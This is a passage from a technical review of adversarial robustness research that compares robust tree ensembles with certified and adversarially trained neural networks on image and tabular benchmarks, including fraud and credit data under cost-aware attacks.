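| Wine | Grape variety (3 classes) | 178 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
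| Ionosphere | Good or bad radar return | 351 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 10,000 | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 |
| Microsoft malware | Will a computer be infected? | 10,000 | 0.007 ± 0.005 |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | Fraudulent payment or not | 10,000 | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 |

The largest budget is about 400 times the smallest, so a single ε for all six would make little sense. On ionosphere, the search gives a fifth of the budget that Chen and colleagues used. But the procedure measures how fragile a forest is, not how much an attacker can change the data. A fraudster can usually change a payment by more than 0.015% of the range, whatever model the bank uses. The low target also limits how much robust training can gain, because if an ordinary forest loses only a tenth of its accuracy, a defence can recover only about ten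 points.

### Eight methods on six datasets

Gerlach and colleagues compared ordinary forests and boosted trees with six defences: forests trained on noisy data, forests of GROOT trees, forests of TREANT trees, forests of trees grown with the four-reply score, boosting with the four-reply score, and the robust boosting of Andriushchenko and Hein. They tuned every method for clean and robust accuracy together, treating the training budget as one of the settings to tune. Earlier comparisons often used the same perturbation budget for training and testing and left other settings at their defaults. Gerlach and colleagues gave each method up to 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and exact verification, and ran everything seven times.

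Each cell gives median clean accuracy, then median robust accuracy. The last column gives the range of training times for the final model, without tuning. Dashes mark methods that could not finish on the larger datasets, so Gerlach and colleagues excluded them.

| Method | Wine | Ionosphere | German credit | Adult | Malware | Fraud | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 97%, 86% | 92%, 83% | 73%, 70% | 85%, 84% | 58%, 41% | 77%, 10% | 0.04–0.6 s |
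| Ordinary boosting | 93%, 84% | 85%, 80% | 69%, 66% | 81%, 81% | 56%, 45% | 76%, 3% | 0.1–2.2 s |
| Noisy forest | 98%, 84% | 92%, 88% | 78%, 50% | – | – | – | 0.09–1.7 s |
| GROOT forest | 97%, 86% | 94%, 92% | 70%, 69% | 85%, 84% | 59%, 58% | 77%, 76% | 0.4–3.2 s |
| Four-reply forest | 95%, 88% | 94%, 88% | 74%, 71% | 85%, 85% | 60%, 57% | 76%, 73% | 0.15–4.1 s |
| TREANT forest | 91%, 77% | 91%, 88% | 69%, 66% | – | – | – | 9–48 min |
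| Four-reply boosting | 95%, 87% | 91%, 80% | 73%, 70% | 85%, 85% | 59%, 46% | 74%, 41% | 0.2–14 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 94%, 83% | 92%, 90% | 73%, 72% | 85%, 85% | 60%, 60% | 78%, 78% | 11 s–47 min |

Several of these columns contain little information. The wine test set has about 36 inputs, and all the robust accuracies except TREANT's are within two inputs of one another. Gerlach and colleagues used the same test set in all seven runs, so repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from its small size. On German credit, labelling every applicant a good risk would be 70% accurate, and no method's robust accuracy is more than two points higher.

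### Do the fraud figures hold up?

The effect is by far the largest on the fraud data, where attacks reduce the ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%, while the GROOT forest's accuracy under attack is still 76%.

GROOT could in principle have achieved this by classifying almost every payment as legitimate. About 3.5% of the payments in the original data are fraudulent, but Gerlach and colleagues resampled them to bring the ratio of the two classes closer to the ratio of their logarithms. Legitimate payments would make up 57% of the sample if the logarithms were taken of the original counts (about 570,000 and 21,000), and 78% if they were taken of the percentages (96.5 and 3.5). The best model's robust accuracy is also 78%.

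The lower share is more likely. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models mostly predict the majority class on this dataset, because those models lose a lot of clean accuracy and gain robustness. (This can only have happened in a minority of runs, since the median robust accuracy of ordinary boosting is 3%.) If a constant prediction scored 78%, switching to it would not reduce clean accuracy. GROOT's 76% is therefore probably well above the score of a constant prediction, though only separate accuracies for fraudulent and legitimate payments could confirm this.

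The forest's fall from 77% to 10% is harder to explain, because it means the attack succeeded 87% of the time when the budget was meant to give a success rate of 10%. Calculated from the medians, the success rates against ordinary forests are 29% on malware, 11% on wine, 10% on ionosphere, 4% on German credit and 1% on Adult. Gerlach and colleagues set the budgets using forests tuned only for accuracy, but tuned the forests in the comparison for robustness too. This difference in tuning can explain success rates below 10% but not those above it.

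On malware, the budget varied so much between runs that the average may have been far too large for many forests. On fraud, it varied by only 2%. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the attack success rate jumps at a particular budget. If a feature takes evenly spaced values and the trees put thresholds halfway between them, many inputs have exactly the same smallest harmful change. Hardly any attacks succeed just below that size and most succeed just above it, so no budget gives a 10% success rate and the search stops at the jump.

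The attack allows only tiny changes, such as 1.52 euros for a payment feature that runs from 0 to 10,000 euros. A model can resist it just by avoiding thresholds extremely close to the data, which may be why GROOT loses only one point. The result shows how badly an ordinary forest can place its thresholds, but a real fraudster could change an amount by far more.

### Why nothing happens on Adult

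On Adult, no method loses more than one point under attack, which the coding of the data can explain. If the features run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0033 changes a person's age by about a quarter of a year and weekly working hours by about a third of an hour. The dataset records both as whole numbers, so neither change can cross a threshold halfway between two values. The budget is also too small to turn one category into another, so the attacker can use only capital gains, capital losses and a statistical weight.

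In Calzavara and colleagues' experiment on census data, the attacker could add up to $2,500 in capital gains or eight working hours a week, and reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 86% to 81%. Under the budget that Gerlach and colleagues found, the same attacker could add about $330 and no working hours. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects the budget more than the robustness of income prediction.

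### Which rankings survive tuning

Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting is still more robust than boosting with the four-reply score on four of the six datasets, by 14 points on malware and 37 on fraud, and the two tie on Adult. In Gerlach and colleagues' median results, four-reply boosting is at least as robust as ordinary boosting on every dataset, and it raises robust accuracy on fraud from 3% to 41%. They nevertheless conclude that it brought no improvement in robustness.

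Unequal model sizes can exaggerate such a lead. On all ten MNIST digits, Andriushchenko and Hein report a robust accuracy of 87.5% for their ensemble and 68.8% for Chen and colleagues' ensemble, but their own trees were up to 30 levels deep and Chen and colleagues' trees were 8 levels deep. On the digits 2 and 6, where all the trees were 4 levels deep, the lead was three percentage points.

GROOT's small advantage over the four-reply score disappears in forests, where each is ahead on three datasets and their average robust accuracies differ by half a point. TREANT, which matched GROOT when Vos and Verwer tested single trees, is behind it on all three datasets where it finished. But TREANT also had the least tuning. It takes 48 minutes to train a model on ionosphere, so 48 hours are enough for about 60 models even without verifying them, while GROOT trains each model in half a second.

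Ordinary forests do much better here than single ordinary trees did in Vos and Verwer's comparison, where robust training added about 20 points on average. The forests match GROOT to within a point on wine, German credit and Adult. Tuning for robustness explains some of this, but the small perturbation budgets must also contribute. Adding noise remains unreliable. On German credit, the noisy forest has the highest clean accuracy of all the methods, but its robust accuracy is the lowest, 20 points below the ordinary forest's.

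### The time needed for exact checking

Tuning for robustness requires a robustness check for every candidate model, so verification can take more time than training. Gerlach and colleagues first tried the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which is much faster than the exact solver, but it gave inconsistent results. They then used the exact solver and saved time by checking only the validation set, a small subsample of the data.

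The solver's running time rises steeply with the depth and number of trees, but once a forest has enough trees, adding more hardly changes the budget ε that the search finds. Gerlach and colleagues therefore suggest searching with a forest of the intended depth but far fewer trees, though they have not yet shown that this works in practice.

Verifying a tuned model on the test set took from about 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest method took about a hundred times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosting and four-reply boosting were the quickest to verify. Ordinary, GROOT and four-reply forests took about ten times as long. The times for TREANT forests and for Andriushchenko and Hein's ensembles were in between.

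Models that were slow to train were often fast to verify. GROOT and four-reply forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while verifying Andriushchenko and Hein's ensembles took about a tenth of their training time. On the ionosphere dataset, verifying the TREANT forest was up to 1,000 times faster than training it. But fast verification rarely made up for slow training, and Gerlach and colleagues consider GROOT and four-reply forests the most efficient choice.

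Andriushchenko and Hein made the solver about a hundred times faster by having it check only whether an attack exists within the budget, instead of finding the smallest attack. It still needed 5.5 days for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their bound took 4.6 seconds and certified 84.2% of the images, compared with an exact robust accuracy of 87.5%. They therefore used the bound to choose the number of trees and the solver only for the final result.

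## Experiments on images: trees against convolutional networks

The MNIST ensemble that took 5.5 days to check exactly was part of a comparison with *convolutional networks*, the standard networks for images, which apply the same small filters at every position. Andriushchenko and Hein consider their boosted trees mainly suitable for tabular data, but they used images because research on robust networks had no established tabular datasets for comparison.

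### The 2019 comparison

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so Andriushchenko and Hein trained ten ensembles per dataset, each to separate one class from the other nine. The prediction is the class with the highest score. If $F_c$ is the score for class $c$, an image $x$ of class $y$ is robust when

$$\min_{c\neq y}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[F_y(x+\delta)-F_c(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

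For each of the nine wrong classes, the difference in brackets is again a sum of trees, so the exact solver and the per-tree bound work as they do for two classes. Training guards against a stronger attacker than the check does, because it fits the ten ensembles independently, as if the attacker could use a different perturbation against each one.

The network figures came from earlier papers on networks that can be certified. Gowal and colleagues trained on interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation. Xiao and colleagues trained networks in which a perturbation can switch only a few units on or off, which makes exact solvers faster. Croce and colleagues enlarged the region around each training image in which the network is linear. Wong and Kolter, and later Wong and colleagues, used bounds from linear programming. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to compute the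 bounds. For the trees, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are equal.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| | Boosted trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 97.3% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| | Wong and colleagues | 86.5% | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boosted trees | 85.8% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
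| | Croce and colleagues | 85.5% | 73.4% | 69.3% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues | 40.6% | 32.3% | 29.2% |
| | Boosted trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| | Wong and colleagues | 28.7% | – | 21.8% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks of Gowal and colleagues are more robust than the trees, because their certified accuracy is higher than the trees' robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, both networks' accuracy under attack is lower than the trees' robust accuracy, so loose proofs can't explain the trees' lead. The MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues can't be ranked against the trees, because it withstood attack on 92.1% of inputs but was proved robust on only 80.7%, and the trees' 87.5% lies between the two.

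The trees came first only on Fashion-MNIST, where the comparison does not include the strongest competing method, the networks by Gowal and colleagues.

Taking figures from other papers also leaves network size, data augmentation and tuning uncontrolled. For example, the MNIST figures for Wong and colleagues come from Gowal and colleagues, who ran the same code and got significantly better results. With 10,000 test images per dataset, gaps of several points are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison covers only particular published networks, and either the trees or the networks might have done better with more effort.

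The image experiments also provide no evidence in favour of small trees. The MNIST ensemble has 37 trees per class and the Fashion-MNIST ensemble has 52, each up to 30 levels deep. Ranzato and Zanella counted 97,279 leaves in the Fashion-MNIST ensemble, or nearly 190 per tree. Robust accuracy on both datasets improved as Andriushchenko and Hein increased the depth to 30. Chen and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST ensemble, with trees 8 levels deep, had almost the same clean accuracy as the deeper ensemble (85.6%) but a robust accuracy of only 34.9%, although its training method also differed.

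These ensembles are still small compared with neural networks. If each leaf requires storing about three numbers, the Fashion-MNIST ensemble stores roughly 290,000 numbers and makes at most 15,600 comparisons per prediction.

### Certified networks in 2026

Networks have since improved their certified accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The comparison by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the same budgets as the 2019 one. Its best certified accuracy is 94.0% on MNIST and 40.4% on CIFAR-10, which puts the 2019 trees about 6 and 15 points behind. It doesn't cover Fashion-MNIST, so it leaves open whether the trees would still lead there. (Ranzato and Zanella's later forest was far less robust there than the 2019 ensemble.)

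The 40.4% result comes from SortNet, a *1-Lipschitz* network. In such a network, if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no output score changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An attacker can therefore lower the correct score and raise a wrong one by at most $\varepsilon$ each, so if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$, the prediction is provably robust without a separate verifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the unquestioned state of the art for this dataset and budget.

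Among networks built from ReLUs, the method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 35.8%. It starts with a teacher, a network that has already gone through ordinary adversarial training. A student with the same architecture then learns by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

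The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. The second is the worst-case loss computed from interval bounds, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

On CIFAR-10, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 73.6% and an accuracy of 42.0% under attack, but a verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds could not certify any of the first ten images. The student's clean accuracy was 53.7%, 20 points lower, and its accuracy under attack was 36.7%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. Exact robustness figures were a clear advantage of trees in 2019, when the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was 11 points for one of the MNIST networks, but they matter much less against a network trained like the student. On MNIST, certification involved almost no loss of accuracy, and the student's certified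 accuracy (94.0%) was slightly above the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.8%).

For boosted trees, training on a provable bound worked best because the bound was tight. For networks, however, Melis and colleagues report that training on tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training on loose interval bounds. They cite research that attributes this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimise. The best current methods combine interval bounds with attacks. The resulting loss is no longer a valid bound, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

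### Networks under standard attacks

Networks that are not trained to be provably robust reach much higher accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced at a budget of 8/255. For most networks, this figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack may overestimate robustness, so the paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), also invites researchers to submit attacks adapted to a particular defence.

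The top-ranked network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has a clean accuracy of 93.7% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 98 robust models for this dataset and budget, and the newest dated from 2024.

| Dataset | Boosted trees, 2019: clean, robust | Best certified network: clean, certified | Adversarially trained network: clean, under attack |
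|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.3%, 87.5% | 98.9%, 94.0% | 99.4%, 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 41.5%, 25.3% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 93.7%, 73.7% |

(The adversarially trained MNIST network is the teacher of Melis and colleagues.)

With a robust accuracy of 25.3%, the trees would rank between the 93rd and 94th of the 98 networks, and their clean accuracy would be the lowest on the list. The leading network's robust accuracy of 73.7% is only an upper estimate, so nobody has proved that it is more robust than the trees. A stronger attack would have to lower that figure by 48 points to reverse the order, however, and the largest correction on the leaderboard so far lowered a network's robust accuracy by 11 points, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

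Smaller corrections can still change which model ranks first. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading network, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust model. A stronger attack has since reduced its score to 73.1%, and it now ranks second on RobustBench.

Making these networks robust also lowers their accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. The ten most robust networks were on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, which classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly.

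### Why splits on single pixels fall behind

A tree that splits on raw pixels tests one position at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that such trees are not the most suitable models for images, because they have no built-in tolerance for shifts or changes of viewpoint. A convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner of an image also detects it in every other corner. A tree has to learn the edge separately at each position, from the training images that have one there. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel falls at roughly the same place relative to the digit in every image. In CIFAR-10 photographs, the animal or vehicle can be almost anywhere, in any colour and against any background. Andriushchenko and Hein added copies of the training images shifted by one pixel, which helps only with very small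 displacements.

Single-pixel splits are also bad at measuring contrast. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.08, and a model has to tell which is lighter in photographs of varying brightness. One network unit can subtract one value from the other and check the sign. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can change this difference by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the unit withstands any $\varepsilon$ below 0.04.

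A tree can only compare each pixel with fixed thresholds. If we plot the two pixel values against each other, the correct boundary is a diagonal line, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. With steps of width $s$, the difference between the pixels can be as large as $s/2$ on the staircase, so the tree is right under attack only if

$$\frac{s}{2}\le 0.08-2\varepsilon.$$

Without an attacker, steps can be 0.16 wide, so about six cover the whole brightness range. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the steps can't be wider than about 0.035, so the tree needs nearly 30. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.04, the number of steps grows without limit, while the network unit still needs only two weights. The tree must also repeat these steps for every pair of pixels whose contrast matters. Most pixels in MNIST are fully black or white, so a single threshold near 0.5 is enough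 there, even with a much larger budget.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Attacks reduce the trees' accuracy by 16 points, slightly less than the 17.5-point gap between clean and certified accuracy for Gowal and colleagues' network. The trees do worse mainly because they misclassify more unaltered images. However, robust training itself lowers clean accuracy, and the comparison includes no ordinary tree ensemble for CIFAR-10 to show by how much. The CIFAR-10 trees were also at most 4 levels deep, so deeper ones might have done better.

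### Evidence that robust networks need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size by changing the width of their networks. On MNIST, they started with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubled the size. The smallest networks failed under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version with layers ten times as wide. With ordinary training, the extra width raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2%. With adversarial training, it mostly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 43.7% to 45.8%.

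Later results on RobustBench show a larger effect on robustness. Two 2021 papers trained networks of several sizes with additional synthetic images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used 1 million for every network, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width. Bartoldson and colleagues give the parameter count for WideResNet-70-16, and the other counts are estimates. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the best known robust accuracy.

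| Network | Parameters | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | 83.5%, 56.7% | 87.4%, 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | about 37 million | 87.3%, 60.7% | 87.5%, 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.5%, 64.2% | 88.7%, 66.1% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | about 414 million | 88.5%, 64.6% | – |

Going from 11 to 267 million parameters adds about 7.5 points of accuracy under attack, but going on to 414 million adds less than half a point. A smaller network can also beat a larger one if it is trained better. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-8, with about 80 million parameters, reaches 71.6% under attack, while an earlier WideResNet-70-16, more than three times as large, reached 70.7%. The leading network, WideResNet-94-16, is larger than either, with roughly 365 million parameters.

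To separate the effects of size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Adding parameters reduces only the first term, so beyond some point a larger network is of little use without more data. With realistic images, the best way to spend additional computation is to increase network size and data at roughly the same rate. With poor images, more of it should go into the network.

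The term $E$ does not shrink as the network and dataset grow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it limits accuracy under attack to about 90%, close to what people achieved in a small study using images altered to fool the leading network. In about a tenth of the altered images, the original label no longer matched what people saw, so even a perfect observer would be marked wrong on them. Training a network to match people would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the leading network. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, but it makes it unlikely that size alone will close the gap.

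A theorem gives a possible reason why robust networks have to be so large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models with $p$ parameters trained on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. They proved that if such a model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input, is at least of order

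$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof uses the fact that a smooth function of many variables is almost constant on most inputs if the inputs satisfy a condition called *isoperimetry*. Points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian or a sphere satisfy it, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Under this condition, the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the noise at all $n$ points is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. This count assumes that the parameters are bounded and that the output changes gradually with them.

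CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million, the same order of magnitude as the size of the best networks. The agreement may be a coincidence. Natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the requirement, while the leading network's 300 million synthetic images would raise $nd$ to almost a trillion. A network trained on that many images also doesn't have to fit the noise in their labels. The theorem concerns smoothness everywhere, whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted class changes within $\varepsilon$ of each test image.

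The theorem sets no minimum size for a robust tree. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite however many splits it has. The tree can still be robust at every input far enough from those thresholds.

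## Experiments on tabular data: trees against neural networks

Splitting on one pixel at a time handicaps trees on photographs, but trees suit tabular data well because a threshold on a single column, such as age, income or type of account, can be informative by itself. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared XGBoost with five networks designed for tabular data in *TabularBench*. On unaltered inputs, XGBoost ranked the two classes best on four of five datasets, mostly by a narrow margin. However, they attacked only the networks, and comparisons of robust trees with robust networks on tabular data are rare. One difficulty is deciding which changes an attacker can make to a row of ages, incomes and categories.

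### Which changes are feasible

A *feasible attack* makes only changes that the attacker could carry out and produces a row that the system would accept. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) lists date of birth and account age as fields a borrower can't alter, and self-reported income and device data as fields a borrower or fraudster can. The lender calculates other columns, sometimes from information the attacker never sees.

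The columns must also stay consistent with one another. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 euros and owes 12,000, and a third column gives the ratio of debt to income, 0.30. If the applicant claims to earn 48,000, the ratio must also change to 0.25. PGD moves each column according to its own derivative, so it would usually produce an inconsistent row that a simple check could reject. The phishing data in TabularBench has 14 rules like this, including one that a hostname can't be longer than the address that contains it.

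An ℓ∞ budget fits tabular data poorly. It limits the change to each column separately, so the attacker can change every column at once, including the date of birth, but can't make large changes that are easy in practice, such as using another email provider. The problem is clearest with categories, which models often receive as *one-hot* columns, one for each option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone changes two columns by 1 each, so a budget below 1 rules out every complete switch, while a budget of 1 allows all of them at once. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can submit a row with 0.4 for Android and 0.6 for iPhone. No real phone could produce that row, but a tree with thresholds at 0.5 would treat it as an iPhone.

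### Networks under constrained attacks

TabularBench covers credit scoring, survival in intensive care, botnet traffic, malware and phishing. Its attack, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), combines two searches, CAPGD and MOEVA. An altered row that breaks the rules for valid data counts as a failed attack. CAPGD is a form of PGD that penalises rule violations and projects the altered row back towards a valid one. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that recombines altered rows for 100 generations and favours those that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that satisfy the rules.

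The attacker can change each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. If every column runs from 0 to 1, this is too small to flip the value in a yes-or-no column, so the attacker has to rely on the numerical columns.

Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that someone would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loans that will not be repaid. They measure clean and robust accuracy on that class alone, so neither counts false alarms. The table gives both measures for phishing. Its last column shows the accuracy over both classes, calculated from the published figures on the assumption that nobody alters legitimate addresses.

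| Network | Ordinary training: phishing found, under attack | Adversarial training: phishing found, under attack | Adversarial training: accuracy over both classes, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6%, 8.9% | 93.9%, 56.7% | 93.1%, 74% |
| RLN | 94.4%, 10.8% | 95.2%, 56.2% | 93.3%, 74% |
| VIME | 92.5%, 49.5% | 93.4%, 69.8% | 92.5%, 81% |
| STG | 93.3%, 58.0% | 94.3%, 90.0% | 86.2%, 84% |
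| TabNet | 93.4%, 11.0% | 99.5%, 91.8% | 70.0%, 66% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained TabNet detects the largest share of phishing addresses, but it also labels most legitimate addresses as phishing and has the lowest accuracy over both classes. Adversarial training raised the five networks' accuracy under attack over both classes by about 10 to 23 points. It lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, by 6 points for STG and by 25 points for TabNet.

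On the credit data, where borrowers failed to repay 20% of the loans, TabTransformer found 69.5% of the bad loans without an attack but only 7.9% under attack. After adversarial training, it found 73.9% and 70.3%, but its clean accuracy over all loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. TabNet approved every loan, the opposite of its failure on phishing, so it found none of the bad loans but was still 79.9% accurate overall. In Simonetto and colleagues' results, STG found 53.6% of the bad loans under attack with ordinary training and only 12.1% with adversarial training, although they write that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases.

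They also added synthetic rows to the training data. The simplest method, Cutmix, swaps half the columns between two rows with the same label, and it gave the best results in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Synthetic rows helped most against attackers with larger budgets. When attackers could alter inputs by up to ten times the usual distance, the adversarially trained TabNet detected no phishing, while a version also trained on synthetic rows detected more than 40%.

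The choice of attack can change which network looks most robust. For ordinarily trained networks, robustness against attacks that ignore the consistency rules was unrelated to robustness against attacks that obey them. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) ranks networks under transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds a harmful change on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one. VIME came last among the robust networks in that paper's phishing test, but it did better than both TabTransformer and RLN under the direct attack in TabularBench.

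MOEVA could also attack XGBoost because it needs no gradient. Simonetto and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not show whether XGBoost would keep its small lead on clean data when attacked.

### Costs and gains

A norm bound is meant to keep an attacker's changes too small to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for tabular data. It isn't clear whether a payment of 201 dollars is noticeably different from one of 200, or an iPhone from an Android phone, and a fraudster may not care whether a change is noticeable. Kireev et al. propose limiting the cost of the attacker's changes instead.

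Each change has a price $c(x,x')$, which can differ between columns and between directions. An attacker with a fixed budget can make any combination of changes that costs no more than $\varepsilon$ in total. A profit-seeking attacker also considers the gain $g$ from a successful attack and goes ahead only if

$$g(x')-c(x,x')\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. If the changes don't affect the gain, this amounts to a separate budget of $g(x)-\tau$ for each input. Suppose that evading a fraud detector takes a stolen card that costs 20 dollars. A thief would not buy one to make a payment of 15 dollars, but would for a payment of 2,000. A defence trained against a fixed budget of 10 dollars would treat both payments as safe from this attack.

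To find attacks, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso treat each version of a row as a point in a graph and each permitted change as a step to another version, with a cost to the attacker. The search follows the most promising versions and needs only the model's scores, so it works on both trees and networks. They found that training against attackers with a fixed budget, counting every input equally, could make a model less robust against profit-seeking attackers, who value some inputs more than others. Training against profit-seeking attackers protected against both types of attacker.

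The defender has to estimate the prices, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists an attacker who pays a certain price also resists one who has to pay more.

An attack's financial cost can also differ from its effect on accuracy. Baviskar attacked a credit-default network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The probability that the network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer fell from 0.735 to about 0.66, and the lender's expected loss rose by about 5%.

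### Trees and networks under the same dollar budget

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) made the most informative comparison of trees and networks so far, in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. They tested robust versions of both on the same fraud data, with the same prices and the same graph search. The data were 600,000 payments (the IEEE-CIS data, which Gerlach and colleagues also used), a million bank applications and about 20 million simulated card payments. They balanced the classes, so a constant prediction would be 50% accurate, and assumed that only fraudsters alter their data.

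The prices come partly from online shops and estimates of black-market rates. False device information costs $0.10, a Yahoo email address $0.12, a fake payslip $10 and a stolen Visa card $20. Using a card in another city costs $0.10 per kilometre of travel. Some email addresses are no longer available to new users, so their price is infinite.

For networks, the obstacle is that PGD moves in small steps, while categories change all at once. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker hold a mixture of categories during training. If $\bar x$ is the original row in one-hot form and $w_j$ is the price of switching to option $j$, the altered row $\tilde x$ must satisfy

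$$\sum_j w_j\,|\tilde x_j-\bar x_j|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \tilde x_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\in i}\tilde x_j=1\;\text{ for each feature } i.$$

The training method, Cat-PGD, takes a gradient step and then projects the row back until it meets all these conditions. During training, an attacker with a budget of 10 dollars can buy half of a 20-dollar card. This is impossible in reality, so the network trains against an attacker with more options than a real one. The final test uses the graph search, which makes only whole changes.

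The method for trees starts with a neural network whose first layer turns each category into a short list of numbers called an *embedding*. It trains this layer on attacked inputs while training the remaining layers on clean ones. It then merges embeddings that lie close together and grows ordinary trees on the result. If two email providers end up with the same embedding, no tree can distinguish them, so switching between them never changes a prediction.

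Merging embeddings is essential because a tree can put a threshold between any two of them, however close they are. For boosted stumps on the bank applications, accuracy under attack was 48.3% without merging and 70.9% at the best setting. Merging random embeddings did not help, so the network has to learn which categories belong together.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack. "Chen training" means the worst-case splits of Chen and colleagues. LightGBM grows boosted trees.

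| Model | Payments, 10 dollars | Bank applications, 1 dollar | Card payments, 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, ordinary | 79.0%, 40.1% | 75.5%, 48.3% | 83.1%, 70.6% |
| TabNet, Cat-PGD | 74.9%, 72.6% | 70.9%, 70.4% | 72.8%, 72.6% |
| Random forest, ordinary | 83.6%, 48.0% | 72.3%, 42.8% | 78.0%, 55.2% |
| Random forest, Chen training | 69.0%, 69.0% | 61.3%, 61.3% | – |
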